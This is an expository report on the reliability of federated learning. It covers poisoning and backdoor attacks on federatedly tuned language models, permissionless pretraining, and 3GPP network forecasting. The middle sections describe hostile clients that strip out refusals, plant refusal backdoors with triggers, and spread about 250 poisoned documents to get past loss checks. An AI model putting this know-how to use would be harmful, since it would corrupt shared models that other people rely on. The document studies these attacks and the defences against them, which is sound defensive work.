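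Prediction intervals with 90% coverage overall can be wrong more often on the nights when the operator relies on them to switch off a base station. Suppose it switches the station off whenever the whole interval lies below some limit, which happens on 100 of 1,000 nights. If traffic exceeds the interval on 30 of those nights, and the interval misses on 70 of the other 900, overall coverage is exactly 90%, but 30% of the intervals the operator acted on were wrong. To find this out, the operator has to measure coverage separately on the nights when it would switch the station off. Even with 100 such nights, it can estimate the error rate only to within about nine percentage points.

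## Language models fine-tuned or trained by untrusted participants

Developers first train a language model on a large, general collection of text (pretraining) and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. In instruction tuning, each example pairs a request with a good response, and some examples are included to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Organisations that can't pool their examples can use federated learning to fine-tune a model together.

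### Small adapters instead of whole models

A client that retrained every weight of a large language model would have to send billions of numbers in each round. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which also appeared in the calibration tests on CLIP, avoids this by training only a small addition to the weights, the adapter. Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos (2026), in *FedLoVA*, attribute its popularity in federated learning to its strong performance and low communication cost. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the model uses

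$$W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling number and only $A$ and $B$ change during training. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With $r = 8$, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. As *ProtegoFed* (2026) explains, $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. The clients and the server then exchange only $A$ and $B$.

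Adapters make updates harder to compare, because doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ changes both matrices but leaves the model the same. Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately is also less exact than averaging their products. If two clients have one-entry adapters with $B = A = 1$ and $B = A = 3$, their products are 1 and 9, which average to 5, but a server that averages the matrices separately gets 2 × 2 = 4.

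### What a test has to measure

A language model can answer the same request well or badly in many ways, so a person or a program has to judge each answer. An image classifier is easier to check because it chooses from a fixed list of labels, and anyone with the right labels can count its mistakes.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, measured safety on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. One measure searches the responses for set phrases. Another, MD-Judge, is a language model that classifies each response as safe or unsafe. For the same model, trained without any attack, the phrase search gave a safety score of 83% and MD-Judge gave 66%. With different honest training data, the scores were 79% and 43%. Helpfulness needs a separate test, and they used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers out of ten.

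### Training the model to stop refusing

Ye and colleagues showed that a few clients can make the shared model comply with harmful requests just by choosing what to train on. Ten clients fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 for 100 rounds. The server drew three clients per round, and each took ten training steps on its own 500 examples. Seven clients trained on ordinary conversations, and the three hostile ones trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. These pairs came either from the public dataset BeaverTails or from another language model. The hostile clients ran the prescribed training program and manipulated only their data, so this was data poisoning.

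The table gives the percentage of responses that MD-Judge rated safe, followed by the helpfulness score. The honest clients used LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| | Attack with public data | Attack with generated data |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2 / 4.19 | 66.2 / 4.19 |
| Plain averaging | 26.0 / 4.14 | 11.4 / 4.19 |
| Median | 23.9 / 3.88 | 13.7 / 3.95 |
| Krum | 27.9 / 4.16 | 16.7 / 4.14 |
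| Repair with existing safety data | 44.2 / 4.11 | 34.3 / 4.19 |
| Repair with data from another model | 84.2 / 4.23 | 83.1 / 4.18 |
| Repair with data from the model itself | 72.9 / 3.73 | 72.7 / 3.89 |

Helpfulness hardly changed under plain averaging, so a test of helpfulness alone would have missed the attack. Ye and colleagues tried six aggregation defences on four combinations of honest and harmful data. None raised the MD-Judge score by more than 5.4 percentage points, and several lowered it. Gains were somewhat larger on the phrase search, reaching 15 points in the best case.

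Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that ordinary and harmful examples both teach the model to answer requests directly and in detail. They compared the directions of the clients' updates and found that honest and hostile clients did not form separate clusters. Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

The small rounds probably made the attack more effective. If the server draws three of ten clients at random and three of the ten are hostile, hostile clients form a majority in 18% of rounds, and the median then favours their updates. But the attack also worked with 50 and 100 clients, 30% of them hostile, and Krum did little to stop it there either.

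The server can make this repair without finding the hostile clients. After the last round, it trains the adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples of its own, some with harmful requests and safe responses, others with ordinary requests and helpful responses. Examples written by another language model worked best and made the model safer than one trained without an attack. Examples written by the poisoned model itself also restored safety but made the model somewhat less helpful.

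*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) warns that a server that trains only on safety data may make the model forget what it learned from the clients, so the ordinary examples matter. It also demonstrates the opposite attack, in which hostile clients train on refusals until the shared model refuses to discuss a chosen topic. For example, a model shared by several clinics might refuse every question about one drug. A safety test would count those refusals as safe, and more safety training would do little to remove them.

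Honest clients can also unknowingly supply harmful examples. *FedDetox* (2026) cleans the data on each client's device before training. Like Tuor's filter, it relies on cooperative clients.

### Recognising a hostile adapter

Newer models have proved just as vulnerable. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Llama's MD-Judge safety score fell from 75.8% to 20.8% when two of ten clients were hostile, and to 7.7% when five were. With two hostile clients, its helpfulness score rose from 2.72 to 3.18, so an operator who tested only helpfulness would have preferred the poisoned model. With three, seven robust aggregation rules left the safety score between 11% and 21%, compared with 15% for plain averaging.

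However, Tao and colleagues disagree with Ye that the updates themselves give nothing away. Ye's team compared whole updates with one another. Tao's team instead trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on updates that they had already labelled as honest or hostile. The probe uses only the changes to $B$ in the model's first layer. It rescales them to a vector $\tilde x$ of length one and computes the probability that the update is hostile:

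$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\cdot\tilde x + c)}}$$

Training before the federated rounds begin determines $a$ and $c$. In the simplest version, the server applies the probe to each client's final update and gives suspicious clients less weight. With three hostile clients, this weighting raised Llama's safety score from 14.8% to 66.0%.

In a stronger version, each client also trains a second adapter used only for detection. If the probe flags a share $\rho$ of the client's training steps, the server multiplies the client's weight by $(1-\rho)^7$. One flagged step out of ten cuts the weight to 48%, and three cut it to 8%. This version reached 77.1%, about the same as without an attack. But a hostile client that controls its own software could train the second adapter on harmless examples and the shared one on harmful examples.

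Tao and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Clients must start from the same random values used in the probe's training, and a new base model may require a new probe. The probe also becomes less reliable as the shared model changes, so two of the three versions stop updating clients' weights after 20 rounds. The probe's training examples didn't overlap with the attackers' data but came from the same collections, so harmful data of a different kind might be harder to recognise.

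### Judging an adapter by what it does

Anyone who receives an adapter can also attach it to the base model and ask questions. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) used this idea in a network of 16 participants that exchanged adapters with their neighbours, without a server. One attacker planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a secret word. Averaging spread the backdoor to participants that had never trained on a poisoned example. It had almost no visible effect for the first twelve rounds, but by the last round the worst-affected honest participant refused up to 78% of requests with the secret word, compared with 5% when nobody attacked.

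Their defence, CHORUS, doesn't require knowing the secret word. Each neighbour gives the adapter prompts that each contain a few examples, one of which pairs an arbitrary word, such as "Placid", with a refusal. An adapter that contains a refusal backdoor copies this example much more readily than a clean adapter does. The neighbours reject the adapter if most of them get refusals to more than 25% of their prompts. In a second test, they collect refusals that the adapter produces without such an example and check whether it seems to have memorised them.

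Each test alone missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters in the main experiment, but together they missed none. Across four combinations of models and datasets, the attack's average success among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. The neighbours rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. CHORUS needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood and wouldn't work under secure aggregation. Biswas and colleagues designed it for refusals, so a backdoor that makes the model recommend a particular product would need a different test.

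### Training that anyone can join

Some projects let strangers on the internet contribute computing power to pretraining, while the organisers supply the text. This gives the organisers an advantage over an ordinary federated server, because they can test updates on the same kind of text that the clients were supposed to use.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system that pays participants in cryptocurrency tokens according to how useful their updates are. A validator, which scores the updates, works through these steps in each round:

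1. It assigns each client a different portion of the text. The client has to train on this portion but may use other text as well.
2. It checks many clients quickly. Their updates must arrive on time and in the right format, and a small sample of their weights must show that they are training the current model. Each failure multiplies part of the client's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24%.
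3. It picks five clients at random and measures how far each update lowers the loss on random text, much as Zeno does but without the penalty for size.
4. It repeats the measurement on the client's assigned text and compares the two results.
5. It ranks the five clients by their results on random text and adjusts their long-term ratings.
6. It averages the updates of the 15 clients with the highest overall scores.

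The loss scores in step 3 vary so much between rounds that a client's raw average is not very informative, but the ranking of clients within a round is more stable. Gauntlet therefore uses OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

Step 4 is meant to expose clients that copy someone else's update. An honest client's update should usually improve the model more on its assigned text than on random text. The validator records +1 when it does and −1 when it doesn't, and keeps a running average. A client that passes 80% of these comparisons averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while a copier passes about half and averages about zero. The overall score is this average multiplied by the client's rating, so a copier's overall score is also close to zero.

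Payment grows with the square of a client's lead over the lowest score. If someone splits one strong client into two that each have half the lead, their total payment falls by half. This discourages people from registering many weak clients, but it doesn't deter an attacker who doesn't care about the money.

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. On three standard tests, the model scored within half a percentage point of a conventionally trained model, though they could only estimate how much text the participants had processed.

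*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At least 70 participants contributed in total. On average, 24.4 sent updates in each round and Gauntlet selected 16.9. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 from 2023. The developers did the later chat training themselves, so the run doesn't show that strangers can safely supply instruction data.

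### What a loss test catches and misses

The loss test is well suited to detecting useless work. In simulations, a client that trained on twice as much text earned a clearly higher rating, and one whose model was three rounds out of date soon fell behind. Random noise and badly scaled updates should also score poorly.

Lidin and colleagues warn that the test may not detect some malicious behaviour and that a client can do damage before its score falls. To limit the effect of a single huge update, Gauntlet rescales updates before averaging them. The 72-billion-weight run likewise scaled them relative to their median length. But if the validator fully tests five of 25 clients per round, a given client has a 33% chance of avoiding the full test for five rounds in a row.

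Random text, like most reference datasets, is unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, so a hostile client that also trains properly on its assigned text could pass even if the validator tested every update. With 15 equally weighted updates, a hostile client that stays among the top scorers contributes one fifteenth of the average each round.

### How few documents are enough?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text it takes to create a backdoor. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included documents teaching the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size tested, 100 of these documents were too few to create the backdoor but 250 were enough, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text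 as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens.

These experiments used centralised pretraining, so any conclusion about federated training is an inference, but the amount of poison looks small enough to worry about. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the standard script in the first Gauntlet run processed about 400,000 tokens per client per round. A hostile client could add one document per round for 250 rounds, and each would make up only 0.4% of the client's training text for that round. Spreading the poison out might even help the attacker, because Souly and colleagues found in related experiments that poison packed densely into a few batches was less effective per document.

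On the other hand, Gauntlet compresses updates before averaging them, which could weaken such a faint signal. And in Bagdasaryan's experiments with much smaller models, data poisoning by a single client in one round failed. Neither Souly nor Lidin tested a backdoor under open participation.

Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If this also holds in federated tuning, adding honest clients won't dilute a backdoor as much as an operator might hope. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, and further clean training weakened some of them.

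An alternative to measuring loss is to check the training steps themselves. *PoTS* (2025) verifies each model update against the previous saved version, and it detected backdoors in most of the models it studied once 10% of the examples in a step were poisoned. One poisoned document per round, as in the Gauntlet example, would be far below that level.

### Sharing answers or parts of a model

Participants can also exchange text instead of updates. In one form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and learns to prefer the better ones. If participants share these answers, a hostile participant can insert malicious text. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) reports that such attacks took effect within as few as 20 training iterations. For most types of attack, checking how probable each answer was under the model, or having another language model judge it, stopped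 up to 100% of attempts. Neither check stopped an attack that used long answers to waste computing time, since honest answers can be long too.

In other projects, each participant holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next participant. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes how a participant holding only one middle section of the model can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. *SENTINEL* (2026) checks the results passed between participants and reports F1 scores above 90% for detecting malicious ones, but the attacks it introduces are meant to disrupt training, which is easier to notice than a backdoor.

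## Mobile networks, where phones and base stations supply the data

A mobile operator can let its network act on a forecast without asking anyone. 3GPP's *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022), a draft from the organisation that writes the mobile standards, covers three uses of this kind:

- **Energy saving.** When the network expects little traffic in a cell, the area that one transmitter serves, it switches the cell off and moves the phones to another.
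- **Load balancing.** The network moves phones or traffic away from congested cells.
- **Mobility.** The network chooses when to hand a moving phone over to the next cell, so that calls don't drop.

The models learn from measurements that phones and base stations already make, such as signal strength, load, location and the path a phone has taken. According to the IETF internet draft *AI/ML security privacy implications* (2025), the end device is the base station in forecasting and similar network tasks, and the phone in speech or image recognition.

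### Who trains the model

The network data analytics function (NWDAF) produces statistics and forecasts in the 5G core, the network's central software. 3GPP's *Network Data Analytics Functional Description* defines two parts that an NWDAF can have, one that trains models and one that uses them to make predictions. A network can have several NWDAFs, each serving its own area.

An NWDAF gets its data from other parts of the network. In 3GPP's *Reference Architecture for Data Analytics*, these include the functions that track phones and manage their connections, the operator's management system, and application functions. An application function can belong to an outside company, such as a video service that reports how often its streams stall.

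In 3GPP's version of federated learning, the clients are the training parts of several NWDAFs, and another training part acts as the server. Phones and base stations are data sources, not clients, and a faulty or hostile one corrupts the data of an honest client. One faulty phone among 10,000 hardly changes an NWDAF's average, but one faulty base station among ten can nearly double it, as in the earlier example of the faulty counter. Unlike the server, the client receives the raw reports, so it can check them for such errors.

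3GPP's TS 23.288, *Architecture enhancements for 5G System (5GS) to support network data analytics services* (2024), specifies all this in its December 2024 draft for Release 19. The part that trains models can use federated learning when it can't obtain data directly, for instance for privacy or security reasons. The part that makes predictions has no information about whether its model came from federated learning. A function that switches off a cell based on a forecast therefore can't apply extra safeguards on the grounds that nobody could inspect all the training data.

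Clients register with a directory inside the network and can list there the areas and sources from which they collect data. The server needs authorisation before it can start training with them. The server can therefore identify its clients, as in a consortium of hospitals, but authorisation doesn't show that their counters work.

Release 19 also adds vertical federated learning, in which clients hold different types of measurement for the same phones. For example, the operator might record signal strength while the video service records when playback stalls. In ordinary, horizontal federated learning, clients hold the same types of measurement for different phones. Outside application functions can take part, including as the server. In a Release 19 security study, 3GPP lists the authorisation of these participants as a key issue because its earlier work hadn't covered participants in different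 domains or regions.

### A training run, step by step

Version 19.5.0 of TS 23.288 is the basis for 3GPP's *Model Evaluation Metrics Enhancement* (2025), a proposal by ZTE, Huawei, Nokia and other companies for the next release. Apart from the new error measures that it would add, the federated procedure runs like this:

1. The consumer, which is the NWDAF that wants the model, tells the server which kind of forecast it needs and how to measure the model's performance. It can also set a target accuracy and a deadline.
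2. The server selects clients and sends them an initial model and a maximum response time.
3. Each client collects data if it doesn't have any, trains the model and sends back the result. It can add its own accuracy figure and a description of its training data, such as the areas covered, the sampling ratio, and the largest and smallest values.
4. A client that can't finish in time warns the server, which can extend the deadline, let the client skip the round, or ask it for the training it has done so far.
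5. The server combines the clients' models. It can also estimate the accuracy of the global model, either from the clients' figures or on a validation dataset if it has one.
6. The server can report this accuracy to the consumer at intervals or once the model reaches the target. The consumer decides whether the model is good enough or training should continue.
7. If training continues, the server sends out the new global model, possibly to a different selection of clients, and can ask them to test it.

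This standardises the messages but leaves most of the judgement to whoever builds the equipment:

| Matter | What 3GPP specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Combining models | That the server combines the clients' models | The rule, including any limit on outliers |
| Describing the training data | A place for the description in the client's report | Which characteristics a client reports |
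| Measuring accuracy | Correct predictions divided by all predictions | What makes a prediction correct |
| Effects of the network's own actions | A message that the consumer has acted on a forecast | How to correct the accuracy figure |

The description of the training data provides an easy check that many federated systems lack. If one client reports a maximum of 2,000 Mbit/s while all the others report about 200, there is good reason to suspect a wrong unit or a broken counter, even though the server hasn't seen any records. But a hostile client can describe forged data as normal.

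The finished model can come with a similar description of its training data, including the sources, the time of collection, and the mean, standard deviation and range of the values. 3GPP notes that this lets a consumer avoid a model trained on data from a particular source at a particular time. An operator who discovers in June that a counter has been wrong since March could use the description to find the affected models, if the training part filled in these optional fields.

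Two more optional fields describe how widely the model applies. One gives the area where it is valid, which could stop an operator from using a city model in the countryside, but the training part works out this area by its own internal logic. The other gives the percentage of phones in a group whose data went into training. A figure of 60% doesn't show whether the missing 40% are a random selection or all the phones in one valley.

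### Accuracy reports from the clients

In the accuracy check in step 7, clients test the global model on their own training data. Models tend to do better on examples they have already seen (see the section on releasing a model), so the result can show that training is making progress, but it is a poor estimate of how the model will do on future data.

The clients also calculate these figures themselves, and the server may stop training once their average reaches the target. False reports can therefore affect training as well as the release decision. If four honest clients measure 88% and a fifth claims 100%, the average is 90.4%, and a server with a 90% target stops training too early. A falsely low figure can keep the server training a model that was already good enough.

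The server can avoid both problems by using its own validation dataset, but the procedure requires one only "if available". The operator could collect this dataset at a few inspected base stations, as with FLTrust's reference dataset.

### Poisoned traffic forecasts

Researchers have tested attacks on forecasting models as well as on image classifiers. Zheng and Li studied both central and distributed training in *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning Based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2022). Their hostile clients didn't cooperate and knew nothing about the other clients' data. Mouri and colleagues later adopted the same restriction for XFED. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that injects made-up traffic patterns and needs little knowledge of the system. It also proposes a defence in which the server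 checks each weight separately and removes values outside a percentile range.

That defence is related to the trimmed mean and probably has the same trouble with honest but unusual clients, such as the three rural stations.

A forecast is a number, so an attacker can choose how wrong to make it. In energy saving, a small error is enough if the true value is close to the threshold for switching off a cell. Suppose the operator switches off any cell with a forecast below 20 Mbit/s, and ten cells have accurate forecasts, one of which is 25 Mbit/s. An attacker who lowers that forecast to 19 raises the average error over the ten cells by only 0.6 Mbit/s, but the network switches off a cell that people are using. A cell with a forecast of 150 would be much harder to switch off this way. The operator can therefore learn more from the errors on forecasts near the threshold than from the average error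 over all cells.

An attacker can also exploit load balancing. If the model predicts that a busy cell will be empty, the network may send more phones to it. An attacker who exaggerates the load at its own cell would push phones onto neighbouring cells.

### Channel estimation

The IETF draft also lists uses of machine learning in the radio link itself, such as channel state feedback, beam steering, and positioning. Many such tasks depend on channel estimation, in which the receiver estimates how buildings and movement have changed a signal so that it can undo the change.

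In the simplest case, the phone sends a signal of known strength 1 and the base station receives 0.5, which gives a channel value of 0.5. When the base station later receives 1.5, it divides by 0.5 to recover the original 3. A model can learn to estimate the channel value from noisy examples. If a hostile client trains on false pairs of received signals and channel values, the shared model might estimate 0.25, and the base station would then recover 6 instead of 3.

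Errors of this kind are harder to trace than a bad traffic forecast, which can be checked against the next day's traffic count. No later measurement shows what the channel was during a particular millisecond. The receiver detects only that a message failed its error check, which noise or interference could also have caused. To tell whether the model is at fault, the operator would have to compare failure rates under the new and old models in similar conditions.

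### What counts as a correct forecast

Release 18 of TS 23.288, published by the European standards body ETSI (2024), defines accuracy information as the number of correct predictions out of all predictions, together with the number of samples. The consumer needs the sample count to calculate a margin of error, and can require a minimum number of predictions before accepting an accuracy figure.

This definition works for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phone will leave the cell. For a forecast of 150 Mbit/s, somebody has to decide how close is close enough, and the specification leaves that to the implementation. The choice can reverse the ranking of two models. Here are invented errors on five nights, in Mbit/s:

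| | Errors | Correct within 10 | Correct within 20 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5, 8, 12, 15, 25 | 40% | 80% | 13 |
| Model B | 2, 3, 4, 6, 250 | 80% | 80% | 53 |

Model B looks twice as accurate as model A with a tolerance of 10, but they look the same with a tolerance of 20. A's average error is much lower, because B was once wrong by 250. If two vendors' NWDAFs use different tolerances, an operator can't compare their accuracy figures, and a server that averages those figures gets a number with no clear meaning.

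Nokia raised this problem in *Accuracy vs Metrics terminology* (2024), a paper for the 3GPP group responsible for the specification. It pointed out that a numerical prediction can miss by a little or a lot, and that a prediction with several parts needs some way to weigh them against each other. Its main complaint was that the specification's wording was ambiguous. Nokia counted 568 uses of "accuracy" in TS 23.288 and 40 of "metric" or "metrics", 15 of them relevant. In those 15, "metric" could mean a request for accuracy information, the measured value, or the method of calculating it. Nokia warned that this ambiguity might prevent equipment from different makers from working together.

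It proposed that 3GPP either drop "metrics" from Release 18 or keep the word, use it consistently and state that accuracy was the only metric so far. Supporters wanted to keep the word so that later releases could add other measures. Nokia doubted that the word would suit extensions nobody had designed yet.

The later proposal, which Nokia co-sponsored, uses the metric field much as those supporters intended. Besides accuracy, a consumer could ask for a loss value, calculated from the differences between predicted and actual values. The report would also name the calculation method, and the server would give all its clients the same metric. The sponsors argue that without this change, operators can't properly assess most of the NWDAF's forecasts and can't implement federated learning.

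The sponsors overstate the second point, since an operator can train a model without an agreed metric. But they are right that the share of correct answers is a poor measure for most traffic forecasts. The proposal leaves the exact formulas to the detailed protocol specifications. The choice matters because squaring the errors before averaging them, for example, would penalise model B's one bad night much more heavily.

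A loss value also creates a problem when a model predicts several quantities, because the proposal allows a plain or weighted average of their losses. The plain average of an error of 13 Mbit/s and an error of 200 phones is 106.5, which mostly reflects the phone error because its number is larger. The quantities need a common scale before their losses are averaged.

False reports can also do more harm when clients report loss instead of accuracy. A client that lies about accuracy can report 0% at worst, which lowers the average of five clients by at most 20 percentage points. Loss has no upper limit. If four clients report a loss of 13 and the fifth reports 10,000, the average is about 2,010. A server that combines losses would need to use the median or another robust rule instead of the average.

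### Confidence in a single forecast

An NWDAF sends a confidence value with its forecast, which 3GPP defines as a "probability assertion, i.e. confidence in the prediction". This value is the model's estimate, made before the outcome is known, of how likely that one forecast is to be right, whereas accuracy is measured over many past forecasts. A model that has been right 90% of the time might warrant 99% confidence on a quiet Tuesday and 60% on the night of a football match.

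3GPP's text doesn't always distinguish accuracy from confidence. A consumer can ask to receive only forecasts that reach its preferred level of accuracy. According to a note, all the forecasts it receives will then have "equivalent confidence", although two forecasts from the same model can deserve very different levels of confidence. If the consumer doesn't ask for this filtering, it receives every forecast on schedule, with its confidence value attached.

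The definition doesn't require the confidence value to be calibrated, but the consumer can measure calibration once the real traffic is known. For a numerical forecast, this again requires a tolerance, because "90% confident of 150 Mbit/s" can't be tested unless someone states how far from 150 the traffic may be. A conformal interval, such as 130 to 170 Mbit/s, already specifies that range.

3GPP (2025) was still working on a study of consistency in its treatment of AI and machine learning at the end of 2025.

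### When the real traffic becomes known

Networks have an advantage over hospitals here because they can often get the right answer simply by measuring it later. The NWDAF waits until the time the forecast covers, collects the measured values (the ground truth), and compares them with the prediction. If accuracy is too low, the consumer can stop using the forecasts for a while or ask for new ones, and the training part can retrain the model or choose another.

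This should catch a model that is out of date or that a hostile client has made worse overall. It is much less likely to catch a faulty source, because the NWDAF collects the ground truth from the same kind of source as the input. Suppose a station carries 150 Mbit/s and its counter has always read ten times too high. The model learns to forecast 1,500 Mbit/s, the counter records 1,500, and the forecast looks perfect. To notice the fault, the operator needs a second measurement, for example from the equipment that carries the station's traffic into the core.

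The comparison can also mislead when the network has acted on the forecast. If the model predicts an overload and the network moves phones away in time, the overload never happens, and a correct warning counts as a mistake. Energy saving can make a bad forecast look accurate. Suppose the model forecasts 5 Mbit/s for a cell where people would have used 60. The network switches the cell off, and neighbouring cells carry the traffic if they can reach those phones. The counter for the switched-off cell records 0, so the forecast seems to be off by only 5 Mbit/s instead of 55.

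Retraining makes this worse because the zero enters the training data as an apparently quiet night, so the next model will be even more likely to switch the cell off. An attacker who lowers the forecast a few times might not have to do anything more, because the network then produces the false data itself.

3GPP addresses part of this problem by letting the consumer report that it acted on a forecast, when it did so, and whether the action will affect the ground truth. The NWDAF may take this into account when it calculates accuracy. The simplest way to do so is to leave out the affected nights, but for energy saving those are the nights when the forecast mattered.

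An operator could instead leave the cell on for a random 5% of the nights when the model recommends switching it off, which gives up 5% of the energy savings. Over 200 such nights, the operator would see the true demand on ten. If 30% of the model's recommendations are wrong, the operator has a 97% chance of seeing at least one error in those ten nights, though ten nights are far too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Those nights also provide some training data for the next model that reflects true demand.

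### Choosing and rating the data

Consumers can influence which data go into a forecast. They can ask for evenly distributed samples, such as the same number from every phone, so that a phone that reports every second doesn't outweigh one that reports every hour. They can also ask the NWDAF to include or exclude extreme values. Excluding them removes readings from some broken counters, but it also removes real peaks, such as match day at a football ground, when the operator may most need a forecast.

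TS 23.288 has a separate procedure for rating untrusted application functions as data sources. The training part may consider these ratings when it finds that a model has become less accurate. In the video service example, an operator might give less weight to stalling reports that repeatedly led to bad forecasts. The ratings resemble the reputation scores discussed earlier and probably share their main weakness, which is that a source can behave well until it has a good rating and then send bad data. The procedure doesn't rate the base stations and phones that supply much of the data.

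### Who has to stop poisoned data

Ericsson proposed in *New Key issue on the robustness of the RAN AI/ML framework* (2022) that 3GPP treat data poisoning in the radio network as a key issue. The topic then went into the draft of TR 33.877, the security study mentioned at the start of this section. According to the draft, an attacker who controls some of the phones or base stations could influence a network's energy use, load distribution and handling of moving phones. The result could be poor service or an outage.

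However, the draft sets no security requirement and leaves countermeasures to the implementation. The stated reason is that the effect of poisoning depends on the algorithm, which 3GPP doesn't standardise, and that several algorithms may serve the same purpose. This was the position in November 2022, when the conclusions chapter was still empty. 3GPP placed the report under change control, the stage after approval, in June 2023, so the draft alone can't establish what 3GPP finally concluded.

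The argument is sound for robust aggregation, because no single rule suits every model, and a standard that required the median might harm the rural stations in every network. It is less convincing for checks that don't depend on the algorithm. Comparing a cell's reported traffic with what is physically possible, or with a second measurement of the same traffic, would work with any model.

The draft also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the algorithm and may be unable to tell how well the attack is working. The first assumption offers limited protection, since the attack by Mouri and colleagues needed no knowledge of the server's rule. The second is doubtful for energy saving, because anyone nearby with a phone can check whether a cell has stopped transmitting.

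Vendors and operators choose the countermeasures, so an operator has to find out for itself how a product handles bad data. The safest place to do this is a test bed separate from the live network, where no real phone loses its connection. The operator can replay a month of recorded traffic, multiply one station's readings by ten or lower another's by a few per cent each night, and see whether the system raises an alarm and which cells it would have switched off. The recorded demand stays the same whatever the model outputs.
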